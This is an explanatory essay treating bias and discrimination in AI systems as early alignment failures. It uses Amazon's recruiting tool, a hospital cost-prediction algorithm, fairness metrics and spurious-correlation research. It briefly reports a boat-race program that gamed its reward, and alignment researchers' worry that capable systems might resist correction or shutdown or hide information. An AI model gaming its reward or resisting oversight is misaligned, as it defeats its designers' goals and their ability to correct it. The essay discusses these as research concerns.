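# Bias and Discrimination in AI Systems as Early Alignment Failures

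## What counts as discrimination by an AI system, and what counts as misalignment

AI systems now help to decide who gets a job interview, a loan or a place in a medical programme. Some of them give worse results to people of a particular race, gender or dialect, which researchers study as algorithmic bias and AI fairness. A separate field, AI alignment, works on making AI systems pursue what the relevant people want, and its researchers worry mostly about systems far more capable than those that screen CVs. Some researchers think the two problems are the same, because a discriminating system has been given the wrong goal or learned the wrong lesson, and a dangerously misaligned system would have gone wrong in the same way. Critics answer that discriminating systems mostly repeat the inequality in their data, or that the fault lies with the institutions that use them. A recruiting tool that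 Amazon built and abandoned shows how hard it can be to choose between these explanations.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

In 2014 a team at Amazon's engineering hub in Edinburgh began building software to read CVs and rate applicants from one to five stars, according to five people who knew the project (Dastin, 2018, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, Reuters). The team made 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and taught each one to recognise some 50,000 terms from past applicants' CVs. Amazon had received those CVs over ten years, mostly from men.

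By 2015 Amazon had noticed that its models' ratings of candidates for software developer and other technical posts were not gender-neutral. The models gave little weight to skills that most applicants listed, such as the ability to write various kinds of computer code, and favoured verbs that appear more often on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". They marked down any CV that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", as well as graduates of two all-women's colleges.

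Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to those particular terms. Dastin's sources did not think this guaranteed fair results, because the models might find other ways of sorting people that were just as discriminatory. *Classification*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, illustrates the problem with browsing history. Visiting Pinterest correlates only slightly with being a woman, but many such weak signals together predict gender quite accurately. A model that ignores explicitly gendered terms can likewise infer gender from the remaining ones, and Amazon's models had 50,000 terms to draw on.

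Besides its gender bias, the tool often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and its results were almost random. Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. It is unclear how much harm the tool did. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. A new Amazon team in Edinburgh soon tried again with a focus on diversity, and Recruiting News Network's *Are laid off Amazon recruiters being replaced by robots?* (2022) describes a later system, Automated Applicant Evaluation, based on an internal document that the news site Recode had seen.

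The training data are a likely cause of the failure. Ten years of CVs from a male-dominated industry show mostly men in technical jobs, and software built to find patterns will find that one. The training target is another likely cause. Goodman (2018), a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union, argued in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* that hiring tools measure success by resemblance to people already judged qualified, usually current employees. On that account, a tool that reproduces the existing workforce is doing what its makers trained it to do. Dastin does not report which outcome Amazon's models learned to predict, so this explanation is only a reasonable inference in Amazon's case.

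An engineer might look at the learned rule, which penalizes the word "women's" although belonging to a women's chess club has no bearing on whether somebody can write software. Even with a sound target, such as job performance, a model could learn this penalty because few successful CVs in a mostly male sample contained the word.

One could also blame the decision to build the system at all. One of Dastin's sources said the company wanted an engine that would take 100 CVs and return the top five, whom it would then hire. Goodman pointed out that people who never get an interview can rarely identify the practice that excluded them and seldom sue, which leaves employers with little reason to be careful. The market for such software is large, but the most obvious figure could overstate it. Fortune (2025) reports that 492 of the Fortune 500 companies used applicant tracking systems in 2024, and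 a tracking system may only store and sort applications.

### Discrimination by treatment and by outcome

An AI system discriminates when it treats people worse, or produces worse outcomes for them, because of their social group or a feature that stands in for it, such as a postcode or membership of a Latino professional association. Bias is broader and covers any systematic difference in how a system treats or describes social groups. It amounts to discrimination when the difference is unjustified. A model that assigns women a higher risk of breast cancer than men is biased in the statistical sense, but the difference is justified and should not be corrected.

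National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) describes two forms of discrimination in US employment law. Disparate treatment occurs when an employer intentionally treats a person less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that looks neutral harms a protected group more than others, and a plaintiff need not prove intent. The employer can defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity, but the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative. Duane Morris' *EEOC Rescinds Its Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance In 2-1 Vote* (2026) applies both ideas to criminal records. Rejecting Black applicants with a given record while accepting white applicants with a comparable one is disparate treatment. An employer who rejects everyone with a record may cause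 disparate impact, because arrest and imprisonment rates differ between groups.

To test for discrimination by treatment, researchers can change a person's group and hold everything else fixed. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan did this in 2004 by sending human recruiters identical CVs under different names. The CVs with white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than those with African American names, a result that *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) cites as ground truth for studying hiring software. Researchers now run thousands of these tests on AI models.

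AI systems fit the legal categories badly because a model has no intent in the sense a court would look for. Amazon's penalty on "women's" comes close to disparate treatment, because the word names the group. The bonus for "executed" looks more like a neutral rule with an uneven effect. The legal standard is also changing. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination, conflict with the statute they interpret. On 28 October the EEOC voted to rescind its guidance on criminal records. Neither step changes the statute, and private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims.

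Fairness researchers say a harm of allocation occurs when a system withholds a resource or an opportunity, such as a job. A harm of representation occurs when a system describes a group in a demeaning or distorted way. Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher, developed the distinction in a 2017 paper with Solon Barocas, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach, and in a conference keynote the same year. According to Packt Hub's summary of the keynote, harms of allocation happen at a definite moment and are easy to count, whereas harms of representation slowly affect attitudes and beliefs and are hard to measure. One of the examples, as Gizmodo reported, was Google's image search, which in 2015 returned almost only men for the word "CEO". The search results did not themselves reject any woman for a job, so an audit that counts hires and rejections would not detect this harm.

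Researchers study harms of allocation by comparing groups with statistical measures, three of which matter most. Suppose a hiring tool gives each applicant a score R and uses it to accept or reject them. Let Ŷ = 1 mean that the tool accepts the applicant, let Y = 1 mean that the applicant would do the job well, and let A be the applicant's group.

- Equal selection rates: the tool accepts the same share of every group, so P(Ŷ = 1 | A) does not depend on A.
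- Equal error rates: the tool wrongly rejects good applicants, and wrongly accepts poor ones, equally often in every group, so P(Ŷ = 1 | Y, A) does not depend on A.
- Calibration: a score means the same for every group, so that of the people who score 0.7, 70% would do the job well, whichever group they belong to: P(Y = 1 | R = r, A) = r.

Equal selection rates, equal error rates and calibration can each hold in a system that few people would call fair. A firm can select from two groups at the same rate but choose carefully from only one, and the people it chose carelessly will then build up a poor record. Equal error rates mean little if the outcome data reflect past prejudice. Calibration tends to emerge from ordinary training, at least where the model can detect group membership, so it is weak evidence that anybody tried to make the system fair. Where groups differ in their base rate,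 the share of people for whom the predicted outcome is true, a system cannot in general satisfy all three criteria, so it matters which one a company means. Amazon now says that it monitors its hiring tools for "comparable outcomes across gender and race identities", a phrase that could describe at least two of them.

### Alignment and the ways it fails

An AI system is aligned when it pursues what the relevant people want from it, and misaligned when it does not. This does not require the system to have a mind. A model that ranks CVs has a goal only in the sense that training has adjusted it to do well on some measure. People disagree about who counts as relevant (the company, the applicant, the public), and the answer can change whether a particular system counts as aligned.

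Misalignment can come from the goal a system is given or from how the system learns. A specification failure occurs when the goal or training signal that designers give a system differs from what they wanted. For example, a call centre that rates its staff on how short their calls are will get short calls, but some will be short because the agent hung up on a customer with a difficult problem. Call length is a proxy, a measurable quantity that managers use in place of the one that matters, and the agents who hang up score well on it.

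A generalization failure occurs when the training signal was acceptable but the system learned a rule that goes wrong on new cases. Suppose a pupil working through a chapter of multiplication word problems notices that he can get every answer right without reading them, by multiplying whichever two numbers appear in the text. The teacher marks every answer accurately, but on a mixed test the pupil multiplies where he should subtract. He had relied on a spurious correlation, a pattern that held in the exercises but was not the reason for the right answer.

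We can tell the two apart by checking how the original signal scores the bad behaviour. The teacher's marking would penalize the pupil's mistake, while the call centre's statistic would keep rewarding the hang-up. For Amazon's tool, the result depends on what the models were trained to predict, which is unknown. If they were trained to find people who resembled past recruits, penalizing the word "women's" probably improved their score, and the specification was at fault. If they were trained to predict good work, and women in those jobs worked as well as men, the same penalty would have made them less accurate on any fair sample of new applicants, and the models failed to generalize correctly.

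### Language models: two terms

Amazon's models did one job, but much of the recent evidence on discrimination concerns language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots. Developers train these in stages. The model first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous amount of raw writing. It can then continue almost any passage in the same style, whether an encyclopaedia entry or a bigoted forum post. The next stage, post-training, is meant to make the model helpful and safe. Developers show it examples of good answers, often ask people to rate its attempts, and adjust it towards the answers that score well. A chatbot that declines to write a racist joke has usually learned to do so in post-training. The ratings are themselves a proxy, since a rater can approve of an answer that is wrong or unfair.

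Many researchers call post-training "alignment". *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026), which compares matched models before and after post-training, uses the word this way in its title. Post-training and alignment itself need to be kept separate, because post-training is an attempt to align a model and can fail.

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes out before it gives its answer. A model screening a CV might write several paragraphs on the applicant's experience, note a gap in the employment history, and recommend rejection. Models tend to solve hard problems better this way, and an auditor can read the reasoning. But the reasoning doesn't include everything that influenced the decision. The model may have rejected the applicant because of the gap, or the applicant's name may have changed the outcome without being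 mentioned. To find out, the auditor has to change the name and run the model again, much as Bertrand and Mullainathan varied the names on CVs they sent to employers.

### Two research communities

Fairness research began with harms to identifiable people. Between 1982 and 1986, an admissions program at St George's Hospital Medical School in London, modelled on the school's past decisions, rejected as many as 60 women and ethnic-minority applicants a year. In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum classified bias in computer systems by whether it came from social institutions, technical constraints, or the circumstances of use. The field grew quickly after 2016, when ProPublica reported racial bias in software that American courts used to predict reoffending. Two years later, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial face-analysis products made errors on up to 35% of darker-skinned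 women and fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men. Lawyers and sociologists joined the computer scientists, and the field started an annual conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, now called FAccT. Its members wanted to stop automated decisions from reinforcing existing inequality and to hold the people behind those decisions accountable.

Alignment research began with an argument about machines that did not yet exist. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that if people could not interfere with a machine once it was running, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Later researchers added that a capable system with a slightly wrong goal might resist correction, since almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off. Small experiments produced concrete cases of systems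 pursuing the wrong goal. In a simulated boat race, a program that earned points for hitting targets along the course stopped racing and circled indefinitely, crashing into the same few targets. Alignment researchers wanted to prevent humanity from losing control of its machines. In 2023 leading researchers and company heads signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

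Amazon's tool is an awkward example for both communities, partly because it was so bad at its job. Suppose instead that out of every 100 CVs it had picked five people who became excellent engineers, nearly all of them men, and ranked women who would have done just as well a few places lower. The managers would have what they asked for, but the women would have a grievance that a court might or might not uphold. Would such a system be malfunctioning, and if so, by whose standard?

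## The case that discrimination is a failure to specify the goal

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) call a system misaligned whenever it chooses its behaviour by a reward function that differs from the true welfare of the relevant humans. A reward function is the rule that scores each action in each situation while the system is being trained. The relevant humans include anyone the system affects, as well as its designer and user. By this definition, a recruiting tool that finds excellent engineers but ranks equally good women a few places too low is misaligned, even if the managers are pleased with it.

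On this definition, problems of fairness and bias in machine learning are "fundamentally alignment problems". Engineers working on fair hiring software want it to distinguish applicants by ability and ignore gender and race, but they struggle to turn that goal into a training signal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see the same failure in the problem of building a powerful system that lets people switch it off, because in both cases the reward the designers wrote down differs from what people value.

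### Why contracts and reward functions have gaps

Computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and law and economics scholar Gillian Hadfield build their case on a much older problem, how an employer can get a worker to pursue the employer's aims. In theory, a complete contingent contract would guarantee this. It would set the worker's reward for every action in every possible state of the world, and a court or some other body would enforce it. Nobody can write such a contract in practice. A promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday looks complete, but neither party means it to hold if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

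Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find counterparts in AI for most of the reasons contracts have gaps. People drafting a contract or a reward function cannot think of every circumstance in advance. Working out each further case takes time and money, so lawyers and engineers both stop early. Lawyers leave out terms that a court could not verify, and engineers leave out goals they do not know how to make a machine learn. Parties to a contract sometimes leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later and renegotiate, much as developers release a system and plan to revise its rewards. The parallel is weakest where one side keeps a contract vague to gain an advantage, since engineers do not bargain with a model over its reward.

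Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield are less interested in gaps that come from bad drafting than in those they think would remain after everybody had done a competent job. They call reward misspecification "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". An engineer who accepts this looks for the imperfect reward function that does the least damage rather than a perfect one.

A garage that pays its mechanics for each completed repair gives them a reason to recommend repairs that a car doesn't need. It can count repairs but cannot easily check whether a diagnosis was honest. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that an employer in this position may do better to weaken the reward for the task it can measure, because a strong reward draws effort away from the task it can't. In hiring, a company can easily measure how fast it fills its posts, but whether it treated the applicants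 fairly is much harder to measure.

People fill many of these gaps themselves. Suppose a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and somebody later puts a vase in its path. The robot will knock the vase over, because its reward depends only on the boxes. A person paid by the box will walk around the vase, because she knows the owner might charge her for it or fire her, and that she would feel bad about breaking it. Lawyers call such unwritten conditions implied terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that alignment will require AI systems that can work out, as she does, how a community would judge an act. They advise against building particular norms into the machine because norms vary too much. For example, nobody would care about the vase if the boxes held medical equipment for a trauma ward.

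Discrimination is a hard test for this proposal. Recruiters in the United States know that law and custom forbid them to reject people because of their race, but the recruiters whom Bertrand and Mullainathan tested favoured CVs with white-sounding names. They broke the implied term, perhaps without noticing. An AI system that learned which acts a community punishes in practice might learn that the community rarely punishes racial discrimination.

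They also propose rewarding a system for the wider results of the activity it serves, and give the example of Google's photo-tagging software, which labelled Black people as gorillas. Google probably lost users, advertising revenue and recruits over the scandal, so software trained on those results would have had some incentive to avoid the label. This proposal has a similar weakness, because it only works when the harm becomes public, and an applicant whom a hiring tool ranks sixth will probably never find out.

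### Misalignment with a society's values

*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) calls this failure "social value misalignment", which occurs when systems conflict with values such as fairness, or with "what we as a society want them to do". Its examples include language software that links jobs to gender stereotypes, policing tools trained on compromised records, and face-analysis products that work badly for women and non-white people.

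In most technical work on alignment, they observe, researchers imagine one person and one machine, and try to make the machine follow the person's instructions, grasp what the person meant, or satisfy the person's preferences. The machine could do any of these perfectly and still produce a bad result, because the person may be misinformed or unethical. For example, a hiring tool could give a prejudiced manager exactly the shortlist he wanted. Social value alignment goes further by requiring that a system embody principles that the people it affects would widely endorse.

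This wider standard is harder to apply. Gabriel and Ghazavi accept that people hold different reasonable moral views and that evidence and argument will not bring them all to agree. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reach a similar point through economics: any measure of social welfare requires a collective judgment about which values to pursue, so a system will always be misaligned with somebody's values. If that is right, calling a system "misaligned" is not very informative until we know whose values it neglected and whether it ought to have served them, a question the philosopher Travis LaCroix treats as a separate axis of the problem. The answer is easy for open discrimination, which the law already forbids and few people would defend. People disagree much more about unequal outcomes, as the current dispute over disparate impact shows.

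Brian Christian brought the same idea to a general audience in *The Alignment Problem* (2020), a book based on interviews with researchers. He begins with biased and opaque prediction systems, including COMPAS, the court software for predicting reoffending that ProPublica journalist Julia Angwin investigated. He then turns to systems that learn from rewards, and ends with machines that infer human goals by watching people, and with the risk of human extinction. Readers therefore meet racial bias as the first example of the alignment problem. This order is persuasive, but it does not prove that the early and late chapters describe the same phenomenon. To show that, we need a case in which someone could see the goal, the training signal and the gap between them.

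### The hospital algorithm

Gabriel and Ghazavi briefly cite such a case as an example of healthcare diagnostics that perform poorly for non-white patients. Their description understates its significance, because the software did not diagnose anybody and performed its assigned task about equally well for Black and white patients.

Many American health systems run programmes that provide dedicated nurses and extra appointments for patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so the health systems buy software to select patients. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. They had the algorithm's input data, its scores, the quantity it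 predicted, and the patients' later outcomes, which outside researchers usually lack.

The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict the cost of their care the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

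The score was well calibrated as a prediction of cost for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients were much sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, and the difference in diabetes alone implies a difference of about 30% in the risk of death.

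The reason was that American healthcare spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of coverage does not explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues point to difficulties with transport, competing demands from work and childcare, distrust of doctors, and doctors' own perceptions of Black patients. An algorithm that accurately predicts these lower costs will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

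To see how many people this affected, the researchers simulated a correction. They repeatedly swapped a white patient just above the cut-off for a sicker Black patient just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those the hospital would automatically identify for extra care rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models on the hospital's data, identical except for what they predicted. The table gives results for the patients each model scored at or above the 97th percentile.

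| Quantity the model predicts | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the predicted quantity from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. It made the model somewhat worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones. The new share is still far below the 46.5% in the simulation, which compared patients on how ill they actually were, information that no model has in advance.

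The doctors did little to correct the disparity. Of the patients enrolled in the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% that random enrolment among patients with similar scores would have produced. The difference was not statistically significant in the test that Obermeyer and colleagues report.

### The proxy and the goal

In a hypothetical programme, three candidates compete for two places. Ann and Beth each have four chronic conditions and Carl has three. Ann and Carl live near a good clinic and see doctors whenever they need to, which costs about $2,000 a year per condition. Beth works shifts and lives two bus rides from the clinic, so she misses appointments and her care costs $1,400 per condition. Next year's bills will be $8,000 for Ann, $5,600 for Beth and $6,000 for Carl. An algorithm that ranks patients by cost gives the places to Ann and Carl. Beth is as ill as Ann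 and more ill than Carl, but she would need a fifth condition to rank above him.

A crude algorithm that predicts cost only from the number of conditions each person has ranks Ann and Beth equally, ahead of Carl. A good algorithm also uses Beth's missed appointments and low past bills, so it predicts her costs more accurately and ranks her third. Predicting the proxy more accurately has made the ranking less suited to the programme's purpose.

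The same structure appears wherever a system optimizes a stand-in. Let a be a decision the system could make, such as a list of patients to enrol. Let V(a) be how good that decision is by the standards of the people concerned, and M(a) the reward the system measures. The two differ by an error e(a):

M(a) = V(a) + e(a)

The system picks the decision with the highest M, which we can call m. The people concerned would have wanted the decision with the highest V, which we can call v. Since m scores at least as well as v on the measured reward, V(m) + e(m) ≥ V(v) + e(v). Rearranging gives

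V(v) − V(m) ≤ e(m) − e(v)

The left side is what people lose because the system optimized the wrong thing. The right side is how much more the measure overstates the value of the system's choice than that of the best choice. An error that is the same for every option does no harm. If the health system spent $1,800 too little on every patient, the ranking by cost would stay the same and nobody would lose a place. Harm comes from errors that vary between options, and it becomes discrimination when the errors vary with social group.

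The inequality also explains how optimization can exploit the gap without the algorithm searching for it. Ranking patients by M favours those with a high V, as intended, but also those with a high e. In the hospital, the patients with a high e are those on whom the system spends freely, and more of them are white, so sorting by cost favours them.

The program that circled the boat-race course has the same structure, with points as M and a well-run race as V. But it found a trick its designers had not imagined, whereas the hospital algorithm only passed on an error already in the billing records. Alignment researchers who worry about systems finding strange new ways to score well will learn more from the boat race, but the hospital case shows how much harm a system can do without finding any.

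What belongs in V is also in doubt. Obermeyer and colleagues grant that the programme exists partly to save money, and a hospital that only wanted to find its most expensive patients specified its goal correctly. On that reading, the problem was the goal. Their data partly resolve this doubt. Care programmes like this one mainly prevent the sudden crises that put people in hospital, but they increase spending on ordinary care and do not reduce costs overall. A hospital that cared only about its budget would thus have done better to predict avoidable costs, and that model put 21.0% Black patients in the top group against 14.1%. So the proxy served the hospital's own interest badly too, though the remaining difference, between 21.0% and 26.7%, depends on whether one values patients' health for its own sake.

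### A careless choice or a lasting problem

The strongest evidence for the misspecification view can also count against it, because the problem was so easy to fix. Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its national data of 3,695,943 patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers then suggested changing only what the model predicted, to an index that combined health with cost. That change cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The fix required no new statistical method and no fairness constraint, a rule that forces a model to equalize some result across groups.

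Researchers had known for at least two decades that American healthcare spends less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. A sceptic can therefore say that the manufacturer chose its target carelessly and corrected it when somebody complained. On this view, the case is an example of the bad drafting that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield set aside as uninteresting, and it teaches us little about whether anyone can specify goals for far more capable machines.

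Carelessness does not explain this very well, however, because almost everyone who built such algorithms made the same choice. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind in 2016, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, university groups and government agencies had built similar tools. The designers also had reasons to use cost, since sick people do cost more and insurers record costs precisely, whereas no database records need directly.

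The usual tests would not have caught the mistake. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, a 2026 paper, describes the case as a "misalignment between target and proxy" and says that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a reliable measure. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, consider bias from badly measured proxies harder to detect than other kinds. The model predicts its target equally well for every group, so it passes a test of that, and the bias comes to light only if someone asks whether the target is the right one. Nobody had asked, although the manufacturer had the data to find the bias and could confirm it from its own records once outsiders raised it.

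The matter remained in dispute after it became public. In October 2019 New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, which sold the algorithm under the name Impact Pro. They told the company to prove that the product did not discriminate or to stop using it, as Government Technology reported. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* quotes the letter as calling the results unlawful "whether intentional or not". UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had confirmed that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost". That was true, but the company was defending M when the regulators were asking about V.

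The hospital algorithm does not seem to be an isolated case. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), which draws on work with dozens of organizations, mostly in healthcare, reports that algorithms aimed at the wrong target are far more common than algorithms that aim at the right one and miss it for some groups. Many emergency departments, for example, decide whom to see first with a scale that depends partly on the resources a patient is likely to use, which vary with race and insurance. Clinics predict missed appointments from past absences, without separating patients who chose not to come from those who could not get there. The claim about how common this error is comes from researchers who look for it, and the playbook doesn't say how many algorithms they examined, so it is weaker evidence than the measurements from the hospital.

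About a sixth of the excess remained after the repair, and the new target is also a proxy. A patient has to see a doctor before anyone records a chronic condition, so the barriers that lower Beth's bills will also hide some of her illnesses. The *Playbook* acknowledges this and advises checking an algorithm against as many measures of health as possible. In the language of contracts, the new target improves the terms but leaves the contract incomplete.

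On this evidence, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield are right that misspecification is routine, since a whole industry of competent people chose the same bad target. Some misspecification is unavoidable, but only because no proxy is perfect. The hospital could have avoided most of the harm with data it already had, and treating every gap as inevitable would make avoidable harm too easy to excuse.

The case is weaker as a model of the dangers that alignment researchers fear most. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield distinguish ordinary systems, whose rewards differ from what people want, from future ones that might hide information or resist a change to their rewards, and they call their ideas about the future systems speculative. The hospital algorithm had no way to resist when its makers changed its target. The researchers could also compare its scores with blood tests and diagnoses, which measured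 illness better than the data it had learned from. Employers often can't make such a comparison, because they can see how well the people they hired performed but not how well rejected applicants would have.

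## The case that discrimination is a failure of generalization

The hospital algorithm did what its makers trained it to do, but other discriminating systems fail by their makers' own standard. The face-analysis products that Buolamwini and Gebru tested did far worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. A better target would not have helped, because the products were failing to meet the one they had. They seem to have learned a rule that works for most people and fails for the rest.

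Alignment researchers worry that far more capable systems could fail in this way. If biased classifiers (programs that sort people or things into categories) fail for the same reason, fairness researchers have been collecting evidence on this problem for years.

### Many rules fit the same data

Suppose a lift-repair company wants a model that predicts which applicants would do the job well. It gave 1,000 past applicants a trial month and recorded honestly how each of them did. Of these, 600 held a diploma from the local technical college and did well, 350 had no training and did badly, and 50 had trained abroad and did well. The model could learn to accept people with the local diploma and reject everybody else. That rule is right about 950 people and wrong about the other 50, so its overall accuracy is

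0.95 × 100% + 0.05 × 0% = 95%

The model could also learn to judge applicants by their descriptions of past repairs. That rule might be right about everyone, but it is much harder to learn than a rule based on one phrase on a CV. The diploma is a spurious correlation, since people are good at the job because of their training, wherever they got it. It is also a proxy for where applicants come from, so a model that relies on it discriminates against foreigners although nobody mentioned nationality.

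Standard training adjusts a model to reduce its average error, counting every example equally. If a group makes up 5% of the examples, a model that is wrong about every member therefore loses only 5 points of accuracy. If the data had 5 foreign-trained applicants instead of 50, the diploma rule would score 99.5%, and the company would probably be satisfied with it.

### Average accuracy and the worst-off group

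In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created this situation with photographs. They pasted birds onto new backgrounds and trained a model to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appeared over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed one on land. They also trained a model to tell blond hair from dark hair in 162,770 photographs of celebrities, of which only 1,387 showed blond men. A model could use the background as a shortcut in the first task and the person's gender in the second.

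They compared two training methods. Here p is a group's share of the training examples and L is the model's average error on that group.

- Standard training minimizes the sum of p × L over all the groups.
- Worst-group training minimizes the largest L, whichever group it belongs to.

The lift company's diploma rule has an average error of 5% and a worst-group error of 100%. A cruder rule that misjudges 8% of the people in every group has an error of 8% on both measures. Standard training selects the diploma rule, while worst-group training selects the cruder one.

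The table gives the models' accuracy on new photographs. In half of the runs, Sagawa and colleagues added strong regularization, here a penalty that stops a model from fitting its training examples perfectly.

| Training method | Birds, average | Birds, worst group | Hair, average | Hair, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3% | 60.0% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Worst-group | 97.4% | 76.9% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
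| Standard, strong regularization | 95.7% | 21.3% | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| Worst-group, strong regularization | 96.6% | 84.6% | 93.5% | 86.7% |

The model with standard training did worse than chance on new photographs from its worst group of celebrities, although it had correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training photographs in every group. It was large enough to memorize the rare cases in training, but it relied on the shortcut for new ones. In the lift company example, such a model would accept all 50 foreign-trained applicants in its records and reject most of those who applied next.

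Memorization also explains why worst-group training alone did not help on the celebrity photos. The model's error on every training group was already close to zero, so the new objective had nothing to correct. Regularization kept the model from memorizing. With standard training, the regularized model then did poorly on the rare group, whereas worst-group training led it to a rule that worked for every group. The improvement came with a drop of about one point in average accuracy, so a company that compared only averages would have chosen one of the models that fail the rare group.

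These results make the two diagnoses harder to separate. When the model could memorize its training data, it met the training objective for every group but still failed on new cases, which is a generalization failure. When it could not memorize the data, it could lower its average error by sacrificing the rare group, so people who cared about that group had specified the wrong goal. The same data and shortcut can therefore produce either failure, depending on the model's size and how its developers restrain it.

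Worst-group training works only if somebody knows which groups to protect and labels every training example by group. The lift company could not have protected foreign-trained applicants without first thinking of them. The protection may also be fragile. When *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the rare group of birds, most existing methods became noticeably less accurate on that group. The paper also notes that the bird data mislabel three landbird species as waterbirds, so the hair figures are more trustworthy.

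### Equally accurate models that stereotype differently

The lift company's records contained 50 people who contradicted the diploma rule. But if nobody trained abroad had ever applied, the diploma rule and the better rule would both have scored 100%. Testing the model on more applicants of the same kind would not have shown which rule it had learned.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on such tests. They trained Google's language model BERT from scratch five times on the same text, changing only the random seed, which sets the arbitrary numbers from which training starts. They then fine-tuned each version 20 times, training it a little further on examples of a particular task, which gave them 100 models that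 differed only by chance.

One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 models' ratings correlated closely with human ratings, at 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers then had each model compare "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking", and repeated this for other professions. A model with no gender stereotypes should rate both pairs as equally similar. For each model, they calculated the correlation between the gap in the two ratings and the actual share of women in each profession. It was 0.3 in some models and 0.7 in others. On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, while the correlation with real employment ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

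A model's accuracy was almost unrelated to how much it stereotyped. The rank correlation between the two was 0.21 on the first task and 0.08 on the second, and neither clearly differs from zero. Picking the most accurate model therefore does little to control stereotyping, but a developer can reduce stereotyping without giving up accuracy. If hiring models vary as much as these do, a plaintiff who needs to show that a less discriminatory alternative existed might find one by retraining the employer's model from a different seed.

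All 100 models in the experiment learned from the same training text, so the text alone cannot explain why some stereotyped twice as strongly as others. But every model showed some correlation, which it most likely learned from that text.

The evidence is thinner for systems that make decisions about people. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a model that diagnoses skin conditions from photographs and compared their accuracy across skin types. Accuracy on one of the darker types varied more between versions than sampling noise would easily explain (p = 0.03). Noise could account for the differences on the other types tested. The researchers describe the analysis as exploratory.

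Some shortcuts come from the data rather than from chance in training. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around lesions they already suspect. The ink predicts cancer better than the image alone, so any accurate model will learn to use it however often developers retrain it, unless they change the data. Amazon could have checked its recruiting tool by retraining one of its models many times. If the penalty on the word "women's" appeared every time, the data favoured it, but if it appeared only in some runs, the data did not determine whether the model learned it.

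### The coin at the end of the level

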